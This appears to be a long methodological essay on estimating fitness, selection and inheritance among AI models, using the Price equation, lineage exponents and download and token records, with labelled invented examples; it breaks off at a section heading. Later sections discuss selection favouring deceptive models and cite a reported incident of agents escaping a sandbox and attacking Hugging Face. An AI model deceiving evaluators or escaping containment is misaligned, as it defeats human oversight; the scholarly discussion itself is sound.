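# Estimating fitness, selection and inheritance from observed AI ecosystems

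## The quantities to be estimated and why they matter

Natural selection changes the make-up of a population when some members leave more copies or descendants than others and the descendants resemble what they came from. Biologists routinely measure it in laboratory cultures and wild populations. Since 2023 several authors have argued that AI systems undergo it too, or soon will. Companies release many models that differ from one another, users adopt some and abandon others, and developers build new models from old ones. Estimating fitness, selection and inheritance in such a population means quantifying each step of that argument from records such as download counts, usage shares and the family trees of published models.

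When one AI model gains users from another, it has grown faster than its rival over some period, but an observer can infer little from this alone about which traits will be common among models later. The two models will differ in price, speed, tone, coding skill and much else, and the observer can't tell which of these differences users responded to. The winner's successor may also lack the feature that attracted users, since a developer can change it in the next release. And if few users made the choice, the shift may be due to chance.

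### Lewontin's conditions

The usual starting point is *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin pointed out that the principles specify no mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic. They also do not require scarce resources. Two bacterial strains with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

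His 1970 wording is slightly too strict, because it requires fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, notes that only the trait needs to be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height is no longer an advantage by then. Similarly, a heritable model trait that users disliked last year would become less common in the next generation of models, even if users no longer care about it.

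Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI systems meet all three conditions, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeated the claim. AI agents could vary in their goals, their models of the world and their ability to plan. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers adapt earlier versions, and reuse architectures, datasets and training environments even when they train a model from scratch. More accurate or efficient agents will tend to spread further. Firms, users or developers do nearly all of the copying (mediated replication), and it is disputed whether copying under a firm's control counts as Darwinian.

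Hendrycks treats inheritance as a condition that any resemblance between successive systems satisfies. This is logically correct, but a yes-or-no test does not distinguish a population whose offspring keep 2 percent of the differences among their parents from one whose offspring keep 98 percent. Selection could transform the second population but would barely change the first.

### How one model descends from another

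AI models can inherit from other models in several ways, and the method determines what a child model can carry over. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with the weights file can copy it exactly. A base model is one that a developer has trained from scratch, usually on a very large body of text, and that others build on. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it answer medical questions. The child starts with the parent's weights and ends with somewhat different ones. Quantization stores the same weights at lower numerical precision, such as 4 bits per number instead of 16, which shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size and usually changes the model's behavior only a little.

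Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, so a merged model has more than one parent. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". This doesn't require copying the teacher's weights, and the student may have a different architecture or belong to a different company, so traits can pass from one family of models to another.

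A model and everything derived from it by these routes form a lineage. One step from a parent to a derived model is a generation, which takes an afternoon for a quantized copy and months for a heavily retrained successor.

Many derived models are hosted on model hubs, websites where people upload and download models and can state which parent a model came from. Researchers have used records from the best-known hub, run by Hugging Face, to reconstruct family trees of models. Many large commercial models are not available there as files. Customers use them over the internet, and outsiders see at most some usage figures.

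### The parameters

Fitness is the expected rate at which a variant leaves copies or descendants. An estimate of fitness means little unless we know what was counted (tokens processed, downloads or derived models) and over what period. A model can have high fitness when measured in tokens processed but leave no derived models because its developer never released the weights.

Godfrey-Smith uses an example to show that fitness depends on how quickly individuals reproduce, as well as how many offspring they have. Every individual of types A and B splits into two, so counting offspring per individual shows no difference between the types. But A splits after one day and B after two, so A multiplies by 2 each day and B by about 1.41, and A takes over the population. Similarly, if two base models each end up with fifty fine-tuned descendants, one within a month and the other within a year, comparing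 the totals would miss the difference in speed. Relative fitness is a variant's fitness divided by the population's average, so a variant with a relative fitness of 1.0 keeps the same share of the population.

The selection coefficient, written *s*, is the growth advantage of one variant over another, measured as the weekly change in the log-odds of its share. With two competitors, the log-odds is the natural logarithm of the variant's share divided by its competitor's. If a model goes from 50 to 60 percent of a two-model market in four weeks, its log-odds rises from 0 to ln(60/40), about 0.41, so *s* is about 0.10 per week. Log-odds are useful here because a constant advantage raises them at a constant rate, while the raw share grows slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. At 0.10 per week, a variant needs about 92 weeks to go from 1 percent to 99 percent.

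A selection coefficient, *s*, depends on which two variants are compared and in what environment. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments on replicating RNA molecules that compared the ordinary type with a mutant resistant to an inhibitor. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute, so *s* was zero. With it, the ordinary type took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0, so *s* was roughly 0.18 per minute.

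Heritability is the fraction of the variation in a trait among parents that reappears among their offspring. It can be estimated by plotting offspring values against parent values and taking the slope of the fitted line. If one parent model refuses 20 percentage points more requests than another, and their fine-tuned descendants differ by 10 points on average, the slope is 0.5. Biologists also measure heritability as the genetic share of a trait's total variance, but Godfrey-Smith observes that this requires genes or something like them. The slope suits a population of models because it can be calculated without assuming any particular mechanism of inheritance.

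For a categorical trait, such as a model's license or declared language, the mutation rate is often more convenient. It is the fraction of parent-to-child steps at which the recorded trait changes. If 30 out of 200 derived models carry a different license from their parents, the rate is 0.15 per generation. Developers make many of these mutations on purpose, but Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random for natural selection to occur.

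Distillation needs a separate measure because the student existed in some form before the teacher influenced it. The transmission rate is the fraction of the gap between the teacher and the student, as it would be without distillation, that distillation closes. Suppose a teacher refuses 80 percent of a set of requests and the student would refuse 20 percent without distillation. If the distilled student refuses 50 percent, distillation has closed half the gap, so the transmission rate is 0.5.

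Drift is change in shares caused by chance and not by a difference in fitness. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes Lewontin's recipe as generally accepted, with most of the challenges to it arising over drift. If 100 developers each choose independently and at random between two equally good base models, the expected split is 50 to 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so a split of 56 to 44 is unremarkable. Among 10,000 such developers, the same percentages would almost never occur by chance. But real developers follow fashions and one another, so chance can produce much larger swings than this calculation predicts. This is why a neutral control is valuable. It is a comparison population with copying and variation but no advantage for any variant.

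The selection gradient is the effect of one trait on relative fitness with the other measured traits held fixed. It separates a trait that causes success from one that merely accompanies it. If the models that refuse least are also the cheapest, refusal can be strongly associated with fitness yet have a gradient near zero. Hendrycks accepts this point in a technical appendix, where he restates the conditions, following Godfrey-Smith, to require that the association between a trait and reproduction be partly due to the trait's causal role.

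### The Price equation

A single identity connects fitness and inheritance to the change in a trait's average. Price (1970) published it in a two-page note on gene frequencies. In its general form it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E_w(z′ − z)

Here z is the value of the trait in a parent, z′ is the average value among that parent's offspring, and w is the parent's relative fitness. The left-hand side is the change in the population's average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is the covariance of relative fitness with the trait, which is positive when parents with higher trait values tend to have higher fitness and negative when they tend to have lower fitness. The second term is the average change from parent to offspring, weighted by the parent's fitness, so changes count more when the parent leaves more offspring.

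The identity is not specific to genes. Price illustrated it with a course that some students fail to finish. If nobody's IQ changes during the course, the covariance term gives the whole difference in average IQ between the students who start and those who finish. Otherwise, the second term accounts for the rest.

In a hypothetical example, three AI models share a market, and the trait is the refusal rate, the fraction of a fixed set of requests that a model declines. Over one period, each model gains or loses market share according to its relative fitness. Each developer then replaces its model with a successor whose refusal rate is 0.10 higher.

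| Model | Share before | Refusal rate | Relative fitness | Share after | Successor's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The average refusal rate at the start is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.41. Multiplying each share by its relative fitness gives the new shares. With these and the old refusal rates, the average is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35, so selection has lowered it by 0.06.

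The covariance gives the same figure directly. It is the sum over the models of share × (fitness − 1) × (refusal rate − 0.41). Model A contributes 0.5 × 0.2 × (−0.21) = −0.021, model B contributes nothing, and model C contributes 0.2 × (−0.5) × 0.39 = −0.039, for a total of −0.06.

Each successor's refusal rate is 0.10 higher than its parent's, so the second term is +0.10 and the average ends at 0.45. The total change is −0.06 + 0.10 = +0.04.

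Users moved toward the model that refused least, but the average refusal rate still rose from 0.41 to 0.45 because the developers' changes more than offset that shift. An observer who saw only the two averages might conclude that the market rewards refusal. If the successors had refused 0.06 more than their predecessors, the average would have stayed at 0.41 and shown no sign of selection. The change in the average therefore does not reveal the direction of selection. The effect of a developer's change also depends on the model's share after users have moved. If only model C's developer had raised its refusal rate by 0.10, that change would have added 0.01 to the average rather than 0.02, because C's share had already halved.

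Heritability does not reveal the problem. In the example, plotting the successors' rates (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) against the parents' (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) gives a slope of exactly 1, the highest possible fidelity, yet the average still moves against selection. The shift appears in the line's intercept. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which a population has fitness differences and a heritability of 0.74 but does not change, because a downward bias in inheritance exactly cancels selection. Anyone estimating inheritance among AI models has to report both the slope and the average shift between parent and child.

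The equation is an accounting identity. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* shows, with an example about songs, that every term comes from information the investigator already has. The equation therefore estimates no unknown parameter and doesn't forecast the next generation, when the covariance may be different. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, likewise values it mainly as a general theory of selection and not as a predictor. When an analyst computes the first term from realized counts, it includes drift as well as selection. The term also measures only association, so model A may have won because it was cheap and not because of the trait being studied.

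The balance between the two terms may differ a good deal between AI models and organisms, since a developer can redesign a trait in one step. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the Price equation and then applies it to fitness. If offspring are exactly like their parents, average fitness must rise at each step by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. In the three-model example, it would rise from 1.00 to 1.07. Harris finds no such guarantee for programs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each gets, and without further assumptions their average fitness can even fall toward zero.

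Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, find, also in theory, that selection on fixed behaviors can take arbitrarily long when the best behavior starts out rare, while the speed of learning that passes to descendants doesn't depend on that initial rarity. If most change in AI traits comes through the second term, a precise estimate of *s* will be of little help in predicting where the average is heading.

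### Why magnitudes matter

Claims that selection will shape AI traits rarely come with measured parameters. Hendrycks writes that Lewontin's conditions make the risk "a question of degree", and that anyone who thinks natural selection negligible must argue either that it will not occur at all or that its intensity will be low, with slow adaptation, few distinct agents and little competition. All but the first of these are claims about quantities, as are their opposites, but his own case rests on the conditions being met, not on estimates of how strongly they are met. The formal models that followed have the same gap. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines when selection would favor AI systems that benefit humans, but describes its thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because several of the parameters involved remain difficult to estimate.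 In one of its calculations, helping humans reduces an AI type's reproduction by 5 percent in each generation and brings no compensating advantage. After 50 generations, the type's abundance relative to one that does not help has fallen to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, of its starting value. With a 1 percent reduction, the figure would be about 0.61. The time this decline takes depends on the length of a generation. If a generation lasts a week, the 5 percent reduction corresponds to a selection coefficient *s* of about −0.05 per week, and the decline takes less than a year. If a generation lasts six months, *s* is about −0.002 per week, and the same decline takes 25 years.

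## Deciding what counts as a copy, a parent and fitness

The first decision in any fitness estimate for AI systems is what to treat as the reproducing unit, a choice biologists who study mice rarely have to think about. A quantized copy of a model and its developer's next release could both count as the model's offspring. The choice of unit determines whether a generation lasts a week or six months. It can also change the fitness values calculated from the same records, and even what ranks as fittest.

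### Candidate units

In the table, a system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. An agent configuration is a system prompt plus the tools and code that let a model carry out a task in many steps. A training recipe is a firm's combination of data, architecture and training procedure.

| Unit | Birth | Death | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Someone downloads or duplicates the file | The owner deletes that copy | The file that served as the original |
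| Running instance | A server or an agent starts a session | The session ends | The weights file, or the agent that started the session |
| Model version | A developer releases it | The developer withdraws it, or nobody uses it | The model whose weights training started from, or the version it replaces |
| Model family | A developer releases the first model on a new base | Nobody uses any member | Often none through weights |
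| System prompt or agent configuration | Someone saves a new or altered text | Nobody runs it | The text or texts the writer started from |
| Behavioral trait | A model acquires the behavior | A model loses it | Every source from which the model could have acquired it |
| Training recipe | A team first trains a model with it | No team uses it | The recipes its designers modified |

Copies of a weights file are exact for practical purposes, so a million downloads of one file make up a large population with a single variant, and selection cannot act on them. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they also lack a source of variation, even though some spread more than others. They also complain that Hendrycks never specifies whether mutations in AI will come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate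 changes. In cells with a nucleus, at most about one copying error per ten billion DNA base pairs survives repair. Among published models, developers introduce nearly all the variation on purpose.

Running instances are easy to count but usually have no descendants. When a chat ends, nothing in it passes to the next one unless a developer stores the text and trains on it. The number of instances therefore measures how much people use a model but provides little information about descent. However, an agent that starts other agents with instructions it has altered is their parent.

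Model versions are convenient units because they have names and release dates, but companies sometimes retrain a hosted model and serve the new weights under the old name. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes current language models as cases of "persistence without descent" because they do not reproduce but retain improvements through retraining, somewhat as Lamarck thought organisms passed on acquired characteristics. On this view, an update is a change within one long-lived individual. The old weights could equally be called a parent with a single child. Both descriptions give the same change in a trait's average, but they give different rates per generation, since a year of monthly updates contains twelve generations if each update is a birth and none if the model persists.

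A model family mostly grows and shrinks without reproducing. Boudry and Friederich put empires and human societies in a similar category, because they can expand at one another's expense without a clear moment of birth. Agent configurations, by contrast, can have unusually well-documented ancestry. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system for self-improving coding agents, picks an agent from its archive and has a language model write a modified version, so every agent's parent is on record.

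Traits are the most misleading unit, because a trait can spread even when its carriers have no advantage. Harris shows formally that the size of a lineage grows by the average fitness of its members, but the number of programs with a given trait also grows when programs without it produce descendants that have it. He calls this immigration. Suppose 20 of 100 models refuse medical questions and every model has exactly one successor. All 20 successors of the refusing models refuse, and so do 8 successors of the other 80, because their developers have become nervous about liability. The trait has gone from 20 to 28 percent, a rise in log-odds of 0.44 in one generation, although every model had the same fitness. Anyone who treated the refusing models as a lineage would mistake this rise for strong selection.

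Training recipes have this problem too, since firms copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff. Even so, much of the selection may happen among recipes. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* (2026) quotes the technologist Eric Drexler's view that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that struggle to survive. If a firm tries ten data mixtures and keeps the best, it has selected among them before the public sees any model. The model version is still the most workable unit for outsiders in most studies, because it has a date and often a documented parent, but they can't detect selection among recipes with an estimate made from versions.

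### Reproduction with outside machinery

None of these units copies itself the way a bacterium does. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* calls such cases scaffolded reproduction. A virus relies on its host cell's machinery to make new viruses, and chromosomes depend on the cell to copy them. Yet viruses evolve quickly, because differences between parent viruses lead to differences in how many offspring they leave and what those offspring are like. Mediated replication by firms and users is also scaffolded, so the fact that people do the copying does not by itself rule out selection.

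A model's fitness depends on the firms, hubs and users around it, just as a virus that multiplies in one host may fail in another. If a hub changes its search ranking, the fitness of many models will change quickly even though their weights stay the same.

### Five measures of fitness

Counting derived models comes closest to a biologist's count of offspring. But it leaves out closed models, whose weights nobody outside the company can build on, and it counts a quantized copy the same as a heavily retrained successor. Measuring the compute, or processing power, that people devote to a model's successors avoids both problems. However, firms seldom publish this figure, and a large amount may reflect the company's wealth more than anything about the model.

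Outsiders have more data on usage growth than on any other measure of fitness, but usage growth can itself be measured in several ways. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* gives the example of a populist policy that appeals to people when they first hear it but that they abandon once they hear the arguments against it. Its fitness is high if measured by initial attraction and low if measured by resistance to abandonment. Similarly, if one model attracts 1,000 trial users and keeps 100 of them after a month, while another attracts 300 and keeps 200, the first is fitter by sign-ups and the second by remaining users.

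Revenue reinvested is the part of a model's revenue that its developer spends on successors. It links use to reproduction, which neither usage nor compute does alone. The link is loose in practice because a developer can pay for a successor with investors' money or spend the model's revenue on an unrelated project.

A fifth measure is survival without reproduction, as in Rainey's persisting systems. We can add survival to offspring by counting a model that is still in service as one copy of itself. A version with a 90 percent chance of lasting another year and an expected 0.3 successors then has a fitness of 1.2 per year. A version with no successors can't have a fitness above 1.0, however long it lasts. Persistence alone therefore never increases the number of versions, although a persisting version may keep gaining users.

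### Expected and realized fitness

Each of these measures can describe either what happened or what one should have expected. Philosophers of biology have argued about the difference because of an old objection to Darwinism. If "the fittest" means "those that left the most offspring", then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition and explains nothing.

The usual answer is the propensity interpretation, which Susan Mills and John Beatty set out in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979). They argued that fitness is a disposition to leave offspring in a given environment, much as fragility is a disposition to break. A fit organism may still die young, just as a fragile glass may never break. In a standard example, lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other goes on to have children. The survivor has higher realized fitness, but it was no fitter on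 this view, because the twins had the same expected number of offspring. The claim that fitter variants tend to spread therefore needs evidence, and it can fail in any particular case.

AI records contain many such twins. Suppose a developer uploads the same weights under two names, and a popular newsletter happens to mention one of them. That one gets 5,000 downloads and the other gets 50. Their realized fitness differs a hundredfold, although their expected fitness is the same. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* defines fitness by realized influence and treats any covariance between fitness and a trait as selection. This works for describing one completed generation, but it would count the effect of the newsletter as selection for whatever traits the lucky model had.

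Estimating expected fitness requires repeated observations, which can come from many users choosing independently, several periods, or several models that share the trait. A company releases a flagship model only once, and merit can't be separated from luck using that model's sales alone. An estimate of its expected fitness therefore has to use data from other models, and depends on how comparable they are.

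Expected offspring in the next period may also be the wrong thing to estimate. If good and bad years alternate, a variant that doubles in good years and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in bad ones has an average yearly fitness of 1.2. But it is dying out, because every two years it shrinks to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of its size. Because growth compounds, the long-run rate is the geometric mean of the yearly rates, here about 0.89 per year.

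### Harris's lineage exponent

Harris builds this compounding into a model of AI systems that design their own successors. When a program *m* runs, it proposes a descendant *n* with probability Q*ₙₘ*. People control the program's fitness, f*ₘ*, but not these probabilities, which follow from the program and the computer it runs on. Harris defines fitness as the amount of computing resources people allocate to the program's descendants. They might base it on performance on an objective task, or on their judgment after talking to the system or testing what it produced. A program that often crashes before producing a successor gets a lower fitness, and one that can never produce a successor gets zero.

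The population starts from one root program and spreads through a tree of designs in which no design ever recurs. To find a lineage's size after *s* generations, one starts with one unit of program *n* and multiplies by the average fitness of its living descendants at each step:

Zₙ(s) = ⟨f(0)⟩ₙ × ⟨f(1)⟩ₙ × … × ⟨f(s − 1)⟩ₙ

The lineage exponent is the value that Zₙ(s)^(1/s) approaches as *s* grows. It is the lineage's long-run multiplication rate per generation, calculated by taking the ordinary average across relatives within each generation, then the geometric mean of those averages across generations.

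In an invented example, people give one program a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. A second program has a fitness of only 1, but it designs well, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. The first lineage leads 3 to 1 after one generation, but trails 3 to 4 after three and 3 to 512 after ten, when it has 0.6 percent of the total. The lineage exponents are 1 and 2. Immediate fitness ranked the programs in the wrong order because it measured how well each program did, not how good a designer it was.

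In one of Harris's examples, every program has two equally likely children, one a little fitter than its parent and one a little less fit, and the size of the step halves each generation. The root has fitness 1, its children 1.5 and 0.5, and its grandchildren 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. The grandchild with fitness 1.25 makes up 37.5 percent of its generation, and since average fitness is also 1.25, its lineage holds that share for another generation. But none of its descendants can exceed 1.5, while the best line approaches 2. Its lineage's share therefore eventually goes to zero, as does that of every program with at least one downward step in its ancestry.

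Harris reviews a biological model in which immediate fitness is misleading for a different reason. A genotype on a tall, narrow fitness peak loses most of its offspring to mutation, so a population on a lower, broader peak can outgrow it. This is called "survival of the flattest". With two dimensions of variation and mutations as wide as the peak, the long-run growth rate is 38 percent of the fitness at the top. Harris does not think the model suits self-designing AI, because it assumes that mutations are equally likely in every direction. It may fit model hubs better, where a base model that still works after careless fine-tuning could leave more lasting descendants than a stronger one whose derivatives usually break.

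The lineage exponent is a limit over infinitely many generations, so it cannot be calculated from a finite record. In some of Harris's constructions the limit doesn't exist, because fitness alternates between high and low in ever longer blocks. Lineages with equal exponents can also differ in success. A lineage with fitness t/(t + 1) in generation t has the same exponent as one with a constant fitness of 1, yet its share shrinks toward zero. An analyst can instead compute Zₙ(s)^(1/s) over a stated number of generations, which is still better than counting children alone. The result can depend on the number of generations chosen. In the two-program example, the better designer was still behind after two generations, at 3 to 2, and took the lead only in the third.

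Faithful copying also matters in Harris's model. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper bound, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only ever reproduces itself at the same fitness, then average fitness approaches the highest reachable value. Published weights resemble a locked copy because they don't change, but only while people keep giving them compute, since a file that nobody runs has no fitness. The model also leaves out much of the existing ecosystem. Its programs don't communicate or adjust their designs to those of rivals, and because descent forms a tree, it can't represent a merged model with two parents.

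### Breeders, ecosystems and domestication

People set the fitness function in Harris's model. Critics of the evolutionary argument say this makes AI development more like dog breeding than natural selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, which don't specify who or what does the selecting. But they argue that Hendrycks starts from this minimal definition and then draws conclusions about selfishness that hold only for blind selection. Breeders, for example, have made many dogs meek by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from mating.

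Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By this criterion, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. Domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since an army that selected AI systems for lethality would also be domesticating them. Boudry and Friederich also use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which places populations on several scales, such as how faithfully they copy and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on accident. The more foresight directs both variation and selection, the further a population lies from the standard Darwinian case.

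Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, make a similar distinction but find it much less reassuring. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that selfish replication then reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems such as Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. They see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward such open-ended evolution. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) replies that the system is still a case of breeding, because its human designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

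The disagreement is about what happens when many people select at once. Müller and colleagues object that with openly published weights, copying is easy and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence fitness, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that domestication usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced medieval crops and dog breeds, and such variety makes it less likely that every lineage converges on one type.

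Müller and colleagues also point out that selection acts at several stages of a system's life. A firm may select for docility, but platforms then select for engagement and attackers for offensive capability, so later stages can undo the firm's work. Boudry grants this but answers that people are still choosing traits they value, as tobacco companies did with cigarettes. He is right that this is not blind selection in the sense of Tierra. But in their paper, he and Friederich note that Darwin placed "unconscious selection" between the deliberate and natural kinds, and much selection by users is unconscious in this sense. Someone who prefers the more agreeable of two answers isn't trying to breed flattering models, but flattery will spread if developers build on whatever users prefer.

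A third objection is that farmers selected for superficial traits such as milk or fur color, which did not affect their control over the animals. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which might affect control. Boudry counters that developers have improved chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. This is weak evidence about systems that act in the world, because a chess program can only choose moves.

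The journal later published a short version of Boudry's reply together with a rejoinder. According to Boudry, the three authors argue that people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behavior alone, and that deception already emerges from training. He answers that breeders judged by outward features for millennia, and that language models only appear to deceive, since their future propagation doesn't depend on whether they deceive anyone.

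That claim is too strong if it covers model versions as well as single conversations. If evaluators rate a misleading answer highly and the developer builds the next version from the model that gave it, deception has affected propagation. Harris shows in theory that when deceiving evaluators adds to fitness on top of real capability, selection favors both. Boudry argues more convincingly elsewhere that laboratories notice deceptive behavior and retrain against it, so its effect on fitness is negative. Data could settle whether the selection coefficient for deception is negative.

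A reader's comment under Boudry's second essay cites the agents running on OpenAI models that broke out of a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident was a failure of containment. Under the criterion of reproductive control, it would show that AI had gone feral only if the agents had left copies that made further copies without anyone's approval. Both sides agree that self-replicating agents of this kind would be dangerous, and both support strict limits on them.

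### Several partial parents

Even if everyone agrees about who is selecting, it can be hard to identify parents and offspring. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* argues that culture is a system of inheritance only as a metaphor or an idealization. Two colleagues who revise a theory by exchanging drafts influence each other repeatedly, so neither is the ancestor and neither has a countable number of descendants. One remedy is to treat the drafts as the individuals, because a later draft can't influence an earlier one. Treating dated model versions as the individuals, with users and developers as their environment, solves the problem of direction in the same way. But if a draft draws a little on hundreds of earlier texts, ancestry stops being informative, and Godfrey-Smith says that with too many parents there are none at all.

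A model trained on web text that contains the outputs of dozens of earlier models is close to that limit. Boudry and Friederich argue similarly that as firms adopt one another's innovations and their lines of descent tangle, natural selection explains less. A merge of two named models is far from the limit, but it needs a way to divide the credit between its parents.

*A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) extends the Price equation to cases where parentage is a matter of degree. Each pair of possible parent and child gets a number between 0 and 1 for how related they are, where the usual equation allows only yes or no. A parent's fitness is the weighted sum of its relatedness to all the children, scaled so that average fitness is 1. As in the usual equation, the change in the average trait is the covariance between fitness and the trait, plus the average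 difference between each child's trait and the value predicted from its weighted parents.

Suppose models A, B and C refuse 20, 50 and 80 percent of a set of requests, an average of 50 percent. They have three descendants. D is a merge of 60 percent A and 40 percent B, E is a fine-tuned version of A, and F is an equal merge of B and C. Adding up each parent's shares in the descendants gives A a fitness of 1.6, B 0.9 and C 0.5. If each descendant matched the weighted average of its parents, D would refuse 32 percent of the requests, E 20 and F 65, an average of 39. Selection therefore lowered the average by 11 points. If the descendants actually refuse 40, 25 and 70 percent, their average is 45, so changes between parents and descendants raised it by 6 points.

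The equation's weakness is that it would also balance with other weights. If every parent of a merge gets full credit, the fitness values become 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6 after scaling, selection contributes −6 points and transmission +1, and the total is still −5. But these weights absurdly predict a refusal rate of 12 percent for E, whose only parent has a rate of 20 percent. That is a good reason to make the weights for each child add up to 1, but many sets of weights meet this condition. Borgstede concedes that influence will often be hard to measure in practice. The proportions in a merge are a sensible starting point, although a model that makes up 40 percent of the merge need not account for 40 percent of the behavior. For a model trained on web text, nobody knows even what proportion came from each parent.

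### When the measures disagree

Choosing the measure can matter more than any of these refinements. Here are invented figures for three models over six months.

| Model | Weekly tokens in January (billions) | Weekly tokens in July (billions) | Derived models | Compute for successors (million GPU-hours) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 | 180 | 2 | 50 | 60% |
| Birch | 50 | 60 | 300 | 20 | 20% |
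| Cedar | 50 | 45 | 40 | 90 | 40% |

Alder, a closed commercial model, has the most users and the fastest growth, with a selection coefficient of about 0.016 per week relative to Birch. It ranks in the middle on compute and has the fewest derived models, two smaller versions from its own developer. Birch has open weights and accounts for almost all the derived models. Cedar is losing users, but its developer has decided to invest heavily in the next version.

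The direction of selection on refusal also depends on the measure. The average refusal rate weighted by tokens rises from 45 percent in January to 48 percent in July because users moved toward Alder. If each model counts once as a parent, the average is 40 percent, but weighted by derived models it is 23 percent, so selection among hub descendants runs strongly against refusal. Weighted by compute, it is 44 percent, which indicates slight selection for refusal. All these figures are correct, but they describe different things. The token figures describe what users encountered over the six months, the derived-model figure describes what hobbyists and small firms have to build with, and the compute figure describes what large developers may release next.

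### Fitness as a product of stages

The multi-stage argument of Müller and colleagues suggests a way to keep such results apart. A model leaves descendants only if its developer releases it, a platform lists it, users adopt it and some developer, possibly the original one, builds on it. Its expected number of derived models is therefore

fitness = P(release) × P(listing, if released) × adopters per listed model × derived models per adopter

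with each factor applying only to models that have passed the earlier stages. Suppose a laboratory trains cautious and flattering variants of a model.

| Stage | Cautious | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of release | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability of listing, if released | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Adopters per listed model | 500 | 1,500 |
| Derived models per adopter | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fitness | 1.2 | 1.2 |

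Usage data would show a flattering variant with a threefold advantage in adoption over a cautious one. Over the whole cycle the two are equally fit, because the cautious variant is three times as likely to be released, which would not appear in any public record. If the laboratory relaxed its checks and released both at the same rate, the flattering variant would also have a threefold advantage over the whole cycle.

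Every estimate of fitness should therefore name its stage, unit and period. Download counts and usage shares measure adoption among released models that platforms list. Family trees on a model hub cover building, but only for models whose weights are available. Companies decide internally which models to release, and outsiders have almost no data on those decisions.

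## Obtaining usable records of use and descent

Two large datasets show which AI models people adopt. One counts downloads from Hugging Face, and the other counts tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, on OpenRouter. Neither was designed to measure fitness, and both need cleaning before use. Records of descent are worse, because most uploaders don't say which model they started from. Researchers have to infer parents from the models themselves.

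### Downloads from Hugging Face

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) published the Hugging Face hub's weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Several of its authors work at Hugging Face and could use the company's internal logs, whereas the public sees only the last 30 days of downloads for each model.

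The download totals count at most one download per user per day. If a company's server fetches the same file 300 times on Monday, the total goes up by one. But someone may also download a file once and run it a million times, and the rule can't correct for that. Downloads therefore measure how often people obtain a model, and only loosely how much they use it.

Longpre and colleagues also drop every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. This removes more than a million of the hub's 1.88 million models but only 2.4 percent of downloads, so it hardly affects market shares. But it can hide differences in average fitness. Suppose developers make 100 fine-tuned versions of base model A and 100 of base model B. Ten of A's versions and fifty of B's get 1,000 downloads each, and the rest get none. The average number of downloads per version is 100 for A and 500 for B, but after the versions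 with no downloads are dropped, it is 1,000 for both.

Models that generate text received 20.3 percent of 2025 downloads among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined in detail. The rest went to image generators, speech models, classifiers and others, so a study of language models has to pick out the relevant models first.

### Automated downloads and the one-year window

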